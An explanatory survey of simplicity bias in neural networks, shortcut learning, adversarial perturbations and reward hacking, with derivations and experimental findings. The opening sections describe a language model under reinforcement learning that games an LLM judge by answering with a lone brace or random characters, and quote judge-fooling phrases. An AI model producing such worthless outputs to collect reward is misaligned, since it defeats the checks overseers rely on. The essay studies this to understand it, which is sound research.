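# Do optimizers exploit simple features first? Evidence from shortcut learning, adversarial examples and reward hacking

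## What does the claim say, and what can "simple" mean?

People who train machine-learning systems can seldom optimize for exactly what they want, so they optimize for a proxy they can measure, such as agreement with a set of labels, a classifier's score, or a grade from another model. Optimizing hard enough for a proxy tends to turn up cases where the score is high but the goal isn't met. Researchers have studied these cases under several names. In shortcut learning, for example, a network recognizes cows by the grass behind them. An adversarial example is an input with a slight change, often invisible to a person, that makes a model get it wrong. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without doing the task. One conjecture about all three is that the optimizer exploits simple weaknesses first and complicated ones later, if at all.

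*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that shows both the appeal of the conjecture and the trouble with it. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on maths problems. A program compared each answer with the reference answer, and if it found no match, a smaller language model decided whether the two were equivalent. For about 450 training steps, the reward stayed close to the marks that GPT-4o, used as a more reliable grader, gave the same answers. Then the reward rose sharply, and GPT-4o's marks later collapsed. The trained model had learned to answer with just "{". When the problem was 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, whose answer is 0.3, the grading model interpreted the brace as the set {0.3}, treated a set with one element as equivalent to that element, and accepted the answer.

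The grader had many flaws, so why did the model exploit that one? When Huang and colleagues tested the grader with 13 kinds of worthless answer, single symbols passed 29.5% of the time, while bare assurances such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" passed 35% of the time. Yet most of the exploits in training were either single symbols or long runs of random characters, and random characters passed only 10.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, described in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a model collapse into giving openers such as "Thought process:" with no reasoning after them. Huang and colleagues' training run produced both a brace, which is about as simple as an answer can get, and a page of random characters, which is not simple, at least by the same standard.

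### Proxies, features and directions

A feature is any function of the input that a model can use to predict or to score, such as the amount of green in a photograph, the presence of a word, or the length of an answer. A direction is a vector along which either the input or the network's internal representation of it changes. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so a direction in input space is also a list of 150,528 numbers, and moving along it means adding a small multiple of that list to the picture. Each layer of the network turns the picture into another list of numbers, the internal representation, and a direction in representation space is a vector of the same length as that list.

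Measuring how far a representation extends along a direction gives a number, and that number is a feature, so people often use "feature" and "direction" interchangeably. But many features correspond to no single direction, and it is also risky to infer from a direction that it encodes a concept. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe earlier work on the language model BERT in which directions appeared to encode simple concepts, but only because of the geometry of the space and the narrow set of examples that people had inspected.

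The phrase "fails along a simple direction" is literal for images and internal representations, which can change in small steps. It applies only loosely to a model's written answers, because no small step leads from "0.3" to "{". For text, the phrase has to mean a simple kind of output.

Optimization pressure is how hard a process selects for a high proxy score. Depending on the process, the natural measure is the number of candidates it searches, the number of training steps, or its distance from its starting point.

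### Three optimizers

Gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error on the training labels. The labels are the proxy, and the outcome of interest is which features the network ends up using. A network with random weights already favours some functions over others, often simple ones. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) ask how much of that preference survives training. "Gradient descent" therefore refers here to the whole training setup, including the starting weights and step size.

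An attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and searches over inputs. Given an image x and its correct label, the attacker looks for a change δ, smaller than some limit ε, that makes the network's error on x + δ as large as possible. The proxy is the classifier's score, and optimization pressure grows with ε and the number of search steps. The attacker can only exploit features the network learned in training, so a bias in training might reappear as a pattern in attacks.

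The third optimizer is a policy trained on a reward. A policy is a model treated as a probability distribution over all possible outputs for each prompt. The reward can come from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons of answers to score any answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes that score as at best a proxy objective. The reward can also come from a judge, a language model that grades in words. Zhao and colleagues define the judge as a function that takes a question, a reference answer and a response and returns YES or NO. The reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The grader that accepted the brace was this kind of judge.

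The mildest way to optimize against either is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the user keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any weights. Most of the training runs against judges in later sections use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO converts each answer's reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). It then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If only one answer in a group of eight is accepted, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the seven rejected answers get about −0.4 each.

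Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, π_ref. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of log π(y)/π_ref(y). With a coefficient β that sets the price of drift, training then aims to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives and which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out for yes/no rewards:

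$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique best policy. In words, the optimum takes the starting policy and multiplies each output's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

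KL divergence also provides a common measure of optimization pressure for this family of optimizers. Best-of-n moves the policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. Lambert notes that training the weights with reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further.

Under the formula, a simple flaw can stay rare or take over, depending on what other acceptable outputs the starting policy can produce. For example, a yes/no judge might accept both correct answers and lone braces, and the starting policy might solve a problem one time in five and write a lone brace one time in ten thousand. Both outputs earn the same reward, so both get the same multiplier, and correct answers remain 2,000 times as common as braces at the optimum. As β shrinks to zero, the optimum approaches the starting policy restricted to outputs the judge accepts, which Dymetman calls the filtered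 model. If the policy can never solve a problem, the brace may be its only accepted output, and in the same limit it would then always write a brace.

Now suppose the rewards differ. One exploit has a starting probability of one in a thousand and earns 0.9, and another has a starting probability of one in a billion and earns 1. At the optimum, the first is more common if β is above 0.1/ln(1,000,000), about 0.007, and the second is more common if β is below that. Lowering β strengthens the optimisation pressure, which shifts the optimum from what the policy already tends to write towards whatever scores highest.

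All this describes an ideal endpoint, which real training runs can miss badly. Huang and colleagues set their KL coefficient to 0. Dymetman points out that in this case every policy that produces only accepted answers scores equally well on the objective, including one that writes only braces. The path training takes determines which of these policies it reaches. Dymetman also argues that when β is small, a real network, which cannot represent the ideal optimum exactly, tends to concentrate its probability on a few accepted outputs. The formula is therefore a guide to what a reward favours, but not to the order in which a policy discovers things.

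### Six measures of simplicity

Arguments about simple features usually rest on one of the following measures, and often do not say which.

| Measure | What makes something simple | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | A short program or text specifies it | A single "{", against one particular run of 1,000 random characters |
| Low frequency | Its value changes slowly as the input changes | sin x, against sin 50x |
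| Linearity | A weighted sum of the inputs computes it | The average brightness of a picture, against whether two of its corners match |
| Large kernel eigenvalue | A very wide network fits it quickly | A label that similar pictures share, against one that alternates between near-copies |
| Few dimensions | The changes all lie in a small subspace | One fixed pattern added to every picture, against a new pattern for each |
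| Short code length under the policy | The starting policy is likely to produce it | An ordinary attempt at a solution, against a lone "{" |

The kernel in the fourth row is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix whose entries measure how far a training step on one example moves the network's output on another. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values across the training set. When a very wide network is trained by gradient descent on squared error, the error along each eigenvector shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so the network learns a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue ten times as fast.

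The sixth is code length under a policy, which is −log₂ of the probability that the policy gives an output. An output with probability 1/1,024 has a code length of 10 bits. For a kind of output, the code length is −log₂ of the summed probabilities of all its members. The probability is that of the whole string, because the judge receives nothing until the policy has written all of it.

These measures apply to different kinds of things. Frequency, linearity and kernel eigenvalues are properties of functions, dimension is a property of a collection of changes, and code length depends on both an output and a policy, so it changes when the policy does. Closely related measures can also differ. Networks tend to learn low-frequency functions early, and they also tend to learn the averages in their data before the correlations. Biderman and colleagues observe that neither tendency is a straightforward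 generalization of the other, because one concerns the Fourier decomposition of the learned function and the other concerns the statistical moments of the data.

A fixed noise pattern can be simple by some measures and complex by others. Suppose we toss a coin once for each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph and write down +1 or −1. We then scale the result until it is too faint to see and add this same pattern to every photograph in a collection. The change is simple in terms of dimensions, because it always lies along one line in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The feature that detects the pattern is also simple, since it is a weighted sum of the pixel values with the coin tosses as weights. But writing the pattern down takes 150,528 bits, and nearly every sequence of tosses has no appreciably shorter description. (If the tosses came from a computer's pseudo-random generator, the program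 and its seed would be a very short description.) In terms of frequency, the noise is far from smooth as a picture, because it has as much fine grain as coarse shading. The weighted sum that detects it, however, is a linear function of the input, and so is as smooth as a function can be.

Parity is nearly the opposite case. It has a very short description, "answer 1 if the number of black pixels is odd", but no weighted sum of the pixels computes it. Flipping any single pixel changes the answer, so its frequency is about as high as a function's can be. The claim that networks prefer simple functions therefore implies that parity should be easy for them if "simple" means having a short description, but very hard if it means having low frequency.

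The brace has the same ambiguity. As text it is one character, but an ordinary policy rarely writes it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, sampled 174,760 answers to maths problems from a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, and only 19 fell into any of 14 families of worthless answers, which include lone symbols. Under that policy, the 14 families together have a code length of about 13 bits, and the brace alone has at least that. An attempt at a solution of some kind has a code length close to zero, because such a policy nearly always writes one.

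The random characters also look different when we describe a kind of output instead of an exact string. Writing down one particular run of 1,000 random keyboard characters takes about 6,600 bits, but the policy did not need any particular run. "Some gibberish or other" takes only four words to describe, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of an astronomical number of strings, which could well exceed the probability of one exact symbol. So the two exploits from the opening case may be equally simple or thousands of bits apart, and we can't tell from the case alone which description is right.

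### The claim in four parts

"Optimizers exploit simple features first" combines several assertions that could be true or false separately. For example, a network might rely on simple features while attackers succeed by exploiting different ones. Testing any of these assertions requires choosing a measure of simplicity before the outcome is known. Otherwise, anyone could find a sense in which the exploited flaw was the simple one, and no result could count against the claim.

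1. Training relies on simple features. When two features both predict the labels, gradient descent fits the simpler one sooner, and the finished network depends on it. Learning early and depending later are separate matters, and a network that picked up the simple feature first and then dropped it would refute only the second. Stronger evidence against this part would be networks that regularly settle on the more complex of two equally predictive features, or whose choice follows predictivity alone, with complexity making no difference.

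2. Attacks run through those features. The changes that fool a network should act on the simple features it relies on. Attacks that work just as well on a network with no simple shortcut to lean on would count against this, and so would changes that flip the network's answer while leaving its simple features untouched. If "simple" means few dimensions, the thing to look for is whether the changes that fool a network on different pictures share directions or point in unrelated ones.

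3. Policies find simple flaws first. Among the flaws that a judge would reward, the first to take over should be the simplest. A run in which an intricate exploit took hold while an equally rewarded short one lay open would be evidence against the version about short descriptions. The version about code length has a different problem, which is that it comes close to being true by construction: a policy that learns from its own samples cannot learn from an output it never writes. It has real content only if the starting probabilities help to predict which flaw wins when a rival predictor points elsewhere. The obvious rival is how readily the judge accepts each flaw. If acceptance alone named the winner just as well, simplicity would be doing no work.

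4. Stronger optimizers keep to that order. More steps, more samples or a more capable model should go through the same flaws in the same sequence and merely get further. This part would fail if a strong optimizer passed over a simple flaw that was still open and went for a complex one, or if a rare but better-paid exploit overtook a common one as pressure rose, which the formula for π* allows. It is also the hardest part to state properly, because a more capable policy changes the measure along with the pressure. An exploit that costs a small model 40 bits, because it needs a page of working code, might cost a large model five, and then the two models have different orders to keep to.

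## Do neural networks learn simple patterns before complex ones?

Neural networks trained with plain gradient descent usually learn simple patterns before complex ones, by several measures of simplicity. This is less certain for the optimizers that developers now use on large language models, and whether it holds also depends on the architecture. Very wide networks show most clearly why patterns are learned in order, because the neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives their exact speed of learning.

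### The order of learning in a very wide network

Take n training examples and let r be the list of the network's n errors, each one an output minus its label. Gradient descent on half the sum of squared errors changes the weights at the rate −ηJᵀr, where η is the step size and J is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every weight. The outputs change at J times that rate. The labels are constant, so the errors change at the same rate as the outputs:

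$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-\eta JJ^{\top}r=-\eta Kr.$$

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the NTK. Now write r as a sum of K's eigenvectors, each with a coefficient cᵢ. If K stays constant during training, the equation splits into a separate equation for each eigenvector, dcᵢ/dt = −ηλᵢcᵢ, with the solution

$$c_i(t)=c_i(0)\,e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}.$$

Suppose one pattern has eigenvalue 10 and another has 0.1. At ηt = 0.3, the error on the first pattern has shrunk to e⁻³, about 5% of its starting size, while the error on the second is still at e⁻⁰·⁰³, or 97%. The second error takes 100 times as long to reach 5%, at ηt = 30. If training stops well before then, the network will have fitted the first pattern and largely missed the second.

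In a linear model, the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are the input values, so the eigenvalues measure how much the training data vary along each of their main directions. A cue that many pictures share, such as grass behind cows, can therefore have a large eigenvalue. In non-linear networks, the eigenvalues also depend on frequency. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) showed that for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's version of sine waves, and derived an eigenvalue for each frequency. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that training splits along the eigenfunctions in this way and that the smoother harmonics are easier to learn. On the sphere, the low-frequency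 functions are therefore the ones with large kernel eigenvalues.

The derivation assumes that K stays constant, which holds in the lazy regime, where the network's width and initial scale let it fit the data while barely changing its weights. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) extends the result in this regime to inputs the network has not seen, and to deep, convolutional and residual networks. In the rich regime, the weights move enough to change J. The network then learns new features from the data, and its initial eigenvectors no longer determine what it learns next. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, regard the rich regime as more relevant to practical performance. The kernel therefore explains why an order can exist, but experiments are needed to show whether ordinary networks follow it.

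### How earlier studies measured the order

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. During training, they used the Fourier transform of the network's output to compare the height of each wave with its height in the target. The network matched the low-frequency waves first, a tendency now called spectral bias. In a less direct test on pictures of handwritten digits, they added a wave to the training labels as noise. Low-frequency noise hurt the network's performance on held-out pictures, while high-frequency noise did little harm at first because the network fitted the true labels before it fitted the noise.

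Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, used linearity as the measure. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, computes each step from a random batch of examples.) They asked how much of a network's success a linear classifier could account for. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the label, the share they credit to the linear classifier is

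$$\mu=I(F;Y)-I(F;Y\mid L),$$

the information F carries about Y minus what it still carries once L is known. On a task that separates five classes of the image collection CIFAR-10 from the other five, they took this measurement when the network first did as well as the best linear classifier. The linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label, while a random classifier that was equally informative accounted for 31%. That comparison flatters the hypothesis somewhat, since on this task many linear classifiers do equally well and the team searched for the one closest to the network. But on three other tasks the best linear classifier was unique, which left no room for a search, and the early stage looked much the same. None of this means that the network's decision boundary is a straight line early on, only that a linear rule gets mostly the same examples right.

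A third group of studies ordered patterns by their statistics. Two classes of picture can differ in their means, for example because one is brighter on average. They can also have the same means but different covariances, for example because neighbouring pixels match in only one class. Higher moments describe relations among three or more pixels. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt found that networks learn differences in means first, then covariances, then higher moments, a tendency called distributional simplicity bias. Researchers can detect it by testing a partly trained network on artificial data that share only the lower moments with the real data. Biderman and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Belrose and colleagues in which the loss on such data fell while the network was learning the lower moments,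 then rose as the network came to depend on higher ones.

Language models go through comparable stages. According to work from 2025 that Biderman and colleagues review, a model's predictions very early in training reflect how common each word is, soon afterwards how common each pair of adjacent words is, and then how common each three-word sequence is. There may be an even simpler stage before these, since *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes networks that begin by giving the same answer to every input, the one that works best overall.

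### Plateaus between steps

In the kernel picture every pattern makes progress from the first step, only at different speeds. Networks that start from very small weights can behave more starkly, with the loss sitting on a plateau, dropping, and then sitting on another. A two-layer network with no non-linearity is enough to show why. For one component of the data, with strength s, such a network has to make the product of two weights, a and b, equal to s. If both weights start at the same small value, their product m = ab obeys

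$$\frac{dm}{dt}=2m(s-m).$$

The growth rate of m is proportional to m itself, so m barely changes while it is tiny. The point where all the weights are zero is a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although the loss could still fall. The time needed to move away from it is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If two components have strengths 1 and 0.5 and both start from m = 0.000001, the weaker one has reached only 0.2% of its final value when the stronger one reaches half of its own. In the kernel picture, with one eigenvalue twice the other, the slower pattern would already be 29% learned when the faster one was half learned. Theorists call the stepwise pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics, because training passes close to one saddle after another and adds a component each time. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) finds a related bias toward low-rank weight matrices in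 deep non-linear networks as they escape the first saddle.

For functions of yes/no inputs, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz conjecture in *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) that learning time depends on the largest jump, meaning the largest number of new inputs the network has to pick up at once. If each input is +1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ only has jumps of one, because a network can find x₁ from its correlation with the target and each later term adds one new input. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone, which is the parity of three inputs, has a jump of three because no smaller part of it correlates with the target. For jumps of two or more, they conjecture that total computing time grows roughly as the number of inputs raised to the power of the largest jump, and they proved a version of this for two-layer networks under technical assumptions. A complicated pattern can therefore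 be quick to learn if parts of it are useful by themselves.

### Changing the optimizer changes the order

Nearly all of this evidence concerns gradient descent or SGD, which few developers of large language models use. Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its gradients, was the usual choice for years. Muon is a newer optimizer that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model. It decomposes the gradient of a weight matrix into directions, each with a strength, and sets all the strengths to approximately 1, so weak directions get steps about as large as strong ones.

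Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, worked out the consequence for a linear model in which the classes are equally complex and differ only in how common they are. Gradient descent learns each class along the exponential curve derived above, at a rate that rises with the class's frequency. In one example, the classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data, and the rates are proportional to 0.625, 0.425 and 0.325. A simplified Muon moves all three at the same constant speed until each reaches its final value, which is 0.80 for the most common class, 0.71 for the next and 0.62 for the rarest. The rarest class has the lowest final value, so it finishes first. Both methods reach the same solution, but they finish learning the classes in opposite orders.

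Losing the usual order can hurt generalization. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, built tasks in which the simplest solution is also the one that generalizes. In one of them, a small transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2, which it had never seen, nearly as well as in steps of 2, but when trained with Muon it did poorly on steps of −2. Another task had seven input formats and seven output formats, and training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. The model trained with SGD learned the rule common to all of them, while the one trained with the simplified Muon fitted the training pairs perfectly and failed on the rest. These are toy problems designed to reward learning a shared rule. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) argues that learning the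 late components sooner can be an advantage when the task is to store many separate facts.

Adam also weakens the bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee et al., 2025) explains this with a two-layer network trained on points in a plane. One coordinate nearly separates the two classes by itself, and using the second would improve the boundary. Gradient descent turns every neuron towards the first coordinate, because its gradient is larger, and ends with a straight boundary. Adam's first step uses only the sign of each gradient, so both coordinates get equal steps, and the final boundary is bent. In one such experiment, the bent boundary was only 0.32 percentage points more accurate. The gap was wider on handwritten digits with a corner patch whose colour matched the label. With the colours swapped at test time, the SGD network got 66.6% right and the Adam network 86%. The SGD network's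 predictions also matched a linear model's on 95.5% of test pictures, against 84% for the Adam network.

These are not fixed traits of SGD, Adam and Muon. Das and colleagues varied the size of an image network's starting weights and tested whether this still affected the network after training. At a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, SGD networks that had all fitted the training set ranged from 85.0% to 58.6% in test accuracy depending on the size of their starting weights. The spread was only about four points for Adam and for Muon, and it disappeared for SGD with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmented data. The size of the starting weights is not a measure of simplicity, but the result suggests that findings from SGD with a low learning rate, which Nakkiran and colleagues used, may not hold for a well-tuned training run.

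### Changing the architecture

Parity is a convenient test of architectures because researchers can make it harder by adding bits without changing anything else. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) trained transformers and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, stacks of fully connected layers) on strings of d bits, where the label was the parity of an unknown half of the bits. With 8,000 examples, both could reliably learn the rule up to d = 16. With ten times as much data, the MLP could learn it up to d = 22, but the transformer got worse. At d = 18, after the same 10,000 steps, the transformer was at chance even on its own training examples. It learned that rule perfectly when the number of steps was increased in proportion to the data, so it had failed because it hadn't trained for long enough.

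Paren also flipped some of the labels at random. The transformers withstood the noise better than the MLPs, which tended to memorize it, but longer strings hurt the transformers more. This may be because transformers have a stronger simplicity bias, which would protect them from noise but also keep them from learning complicated rules. Paren acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses, since at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, and it also had a lower learning rate and more regularization. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters and colleagues, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an older recurrent design. LSTMs generally failed on noisy inputs, while transformers succeeded on some functions and failed on others. The paper attributes the transformers' behaviour to a preference for functions of low sensitivity,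 whose output seldom changes when one input bit is flipped.

These experiments also suggest that frequency is an incomplete measure of simplicity. Parity is a high-frequency function, yet at d = 16 both of Paren's networks learned the rule for all 65,536 possible strings from an eighth of them, when they could have memorized those examples. A bias towards low frequency alone would not predict this, but a bias towards short descriptions would. The simplicity bias can even be reversed. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues designed activation functions, the non-linear steps between layers, that make networks favour complex functions.

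### Does the preference come from the data?

Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that networks merely favour patterns that occur often, and that the frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. This would weaken much of the classic evidence. Experiments on photographs can't easily separate this explanation from a preference for simplicity itself. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found spectral bias in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but also found that the bias is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

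Artificial data make it easier to tell whether the preference for simple patterns comes from the network or from the data. In a second version of the sine-wave experiment, Rahaman and colleagues made the fastest wave ten times as tall as the slowest, so that it accounted for a hundred times as much of the target's variance. The network still fitted the slow waves first. A preference for whatever is most prominent in the data would have produced the opposite order. The calculations for evenly spread points on a sphere also suggest that the preference doesn't come from the data, because such inputs have no natural structure that could produce it. The data alone also can't explain why Muon and gradient descent learn the same dataset in different orders.

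The objection is partly right. In the class-frequency model every class is equally complex, and frequency alone decides which one gradient descent learns first. In a clearer example, Dragutinović and colleagues marked each picture of a handwritten digit with one extra pixel whose position identified the digit. One pixel is simpler than a handwritten shape by almost any description, but at modest brightness the SGD network relied on the shape for most of training and still favoured it at the end, while the Muon network came to favour the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon did better on digits without the pixel. SGD's preference apparently depended on how much each feature contributed to the variation in the pictures. Gradient descent does have a preference of its own, but in ordinary data its effect is mixed with the effects of how common and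 how prominent each pattern is, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### Learned first and relied on at the end

The early advantage of simple patterns does not always last. In the kernel picture, every error with a positive eigenvalue eventually shrinks to zero, so a network trained for long enough fits the slow patterns as well as the fast ones. Belrose's U-shaped curves show a network coming to rely less on the statistics it learned first. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) predicts a similar shift from simple features to complex ones as the training set grows. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, found that the network added to its early rule without discarding it. The share of its success that they could credit to the linear classifier levelled off and stayed there, even after the network had fitted every training example.

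A network can also learn a feature and make almost no use of it. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. The digit matched the label 95% of the time, and the vehicle always did. They scored each network on the combination of digit and vehicle it handled worst, which in practice is one where the two disagree. Networks trained with SGD got 0.8% of those pictures right. When the researchers retrained only the last layer, using balanced data, the score rose to 71%, so most of the information about the vehicle was already present in the earlier layers. For Adam, the two scores were 14% and 85%. Testing whether a network has learned the complex feature would therefore give a different result from testing whether it relies on that feature.

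In one setting, theory establishes which features the trained network relies on. Morwani and colleagues consider a very wide network with one hidden layer, in the rich regime, and data where a single coordinate separates two classes with a straight cut. Any number of other coordinates may also separate the classes perfectly, but only with a more complicated boundary. They prove that if training converges, then under some technical conditions the trained network depends only on the first coordinate. This happens because training of this kind converges to the classifier with the largest margin, meaning the one whose least confident correct answer is as confident as possible, and here that classifier uses only the straight cut. The theorem requires the simple feature to always predict the class correctly, so it does not cover the stacked pictures, where the digit was sometimes wrong.

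## When a simple cue competes with a better one, which does the network use?

Shortcut features usually compete with more reliable ones. In a photo of a cow, for example, the grass in the background competes with the cow's shape. In controlled experiments, networks often rely on the simple cue anyway, sometimes exclusively. This reliance decreases as the training set grows, and large language models follow the pattern only loosely.

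### One straight cut against 49 slabs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which they could measure each feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In a "linear" coordinate, one class lies between 0.1 and 1 and the other between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut separates them. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the two classes alternate along five stretches of the line, so a classifier needs four cuts. Every example in their main dataset had one linear coordinate and 49 independent 5-slab coordinates, and any one of the 50 was enough to predict the label perfectly. They then rotated the space so that no single input number corresponded to a feature.

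To test what a trained network relied on, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which preserves the feature's overall distribution but removes its information about the label. They scored the networks by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC), which here is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Shuffling the linear coordinate reduced the AUC from 1 to 0.5. Shuffling all 49 slabs at once left it at 1 and hardly changed the network's outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a wide fully connected network with 249 slabs. Networks given the same number of examples without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

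The team found the same thing in stacked pictures like those Vasudeva and colleagues later used, with a handwritten digit above a car or truck, but here the digit always matched the label. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and shuffling the vehicles did not change it, even though GoogLeNet, one of the four, could classify the vehicles alone with 95.4% accuracy. The test measures only whether the networks relied on the vehicles, so their earlier layers may still have held information about them.

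A network can ignore a redundant feature without losing accuracy on ordinary test data, so Shah and colleagues also made the simple cue less predictive than the others. In a tenth of the examples, they placed the linear coordinate between −0.1 and 0.1, where it carries no information about the class. That coordinate alone then allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of the other coordinates, now 7-slabs, still allowed 100%. Six fully connected networks all reached a test accuracy of 94% or 95%, and dropped to chance when the team shuffled the linear coordinate. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, more than the linear coordinate allows, so they must have memorized many of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a slab. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not help.

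For a small network and a similar dataset, the team proved why this can happen. The data have one linear coordinate, one 3-slab coordinate and many noise coordinates. After a few steps of gradient descent, the network's weights on the linear coordinate are larger than those on the slab by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of coordinates, and the slab weights have hardly moved. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the network classifies with enough confidence. Once the network can do that for nearly every example using the linear coordinate, almost no gradient remains for learning the slab. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) goes further for networks that have to learn whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It shows that the spurious feature competes with the true one during training and eventually suppresses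 it, whereas in the kernel picture the network always learns the slower pattern eventually.

Shah and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, single fixed changes that fool a network on many inputs, and found that between 99.3% and 99.9% of each change fell on the simplest feature. For the stacked pictures, the change fell almost entirely on a few pixels of the digit. Networks of different types had essentially the same perturbation. These datasets contain one dominant simple cue by design, so attacks on natural images may not work the same way. Two common remedies, combining several networks and training on attacked inputs, also failed to make the networks use any complex feature on these datasets.

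### Predictivity and availability

Counting straight pieces is only one way to measure how easy a cue is. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the training label, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. The paper uses artificial data to change one while holding the other fixed.

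Each example starts from two hidden numbers, a shortcut value z_s and a core value z_c. Both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The further apart the centres, the more often the sign of the number gives the right class. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. The input to the network is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

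where w_s and w_c are random directions and the α's set how strongly each feature shows up in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available without adding any information, since a classifier could undo the change by dividing by α_s. By the earlier list of measures, this gives the shortcut a larger kernel eigenvalue but doesn't make it any more linear or any shorter to describe.

Measuring the bias takes some care, because the two features are correlated and even an ideal classifier relies on both. Hermann and colleagues test a trained network on an even grid of n = 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. With ŷ equal to 1 for one class and 0 for the other, they calculate

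$$R=\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s,i})\Big|-\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c,i})\Big|\right).$$

R is +1 for a network that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. The shortcut bias is the network's R minus the R of the statistically optimal classifier, whose decision boundary for these data is a straight line.

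When both features were 90% predictive, an eight-layer network favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, the network favoured it even though it was less predictive. With a shortcut that was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, adding layers increased the bias. Networks with non-linear units (ReLU or tanh) were clearly biased, while linear networks on the same data were relatively unbiased. In a separate test, the team kept the strengths equal and hid the core feature behind several random non-linear layers. The networks then preferred the less deeply hidden feature.

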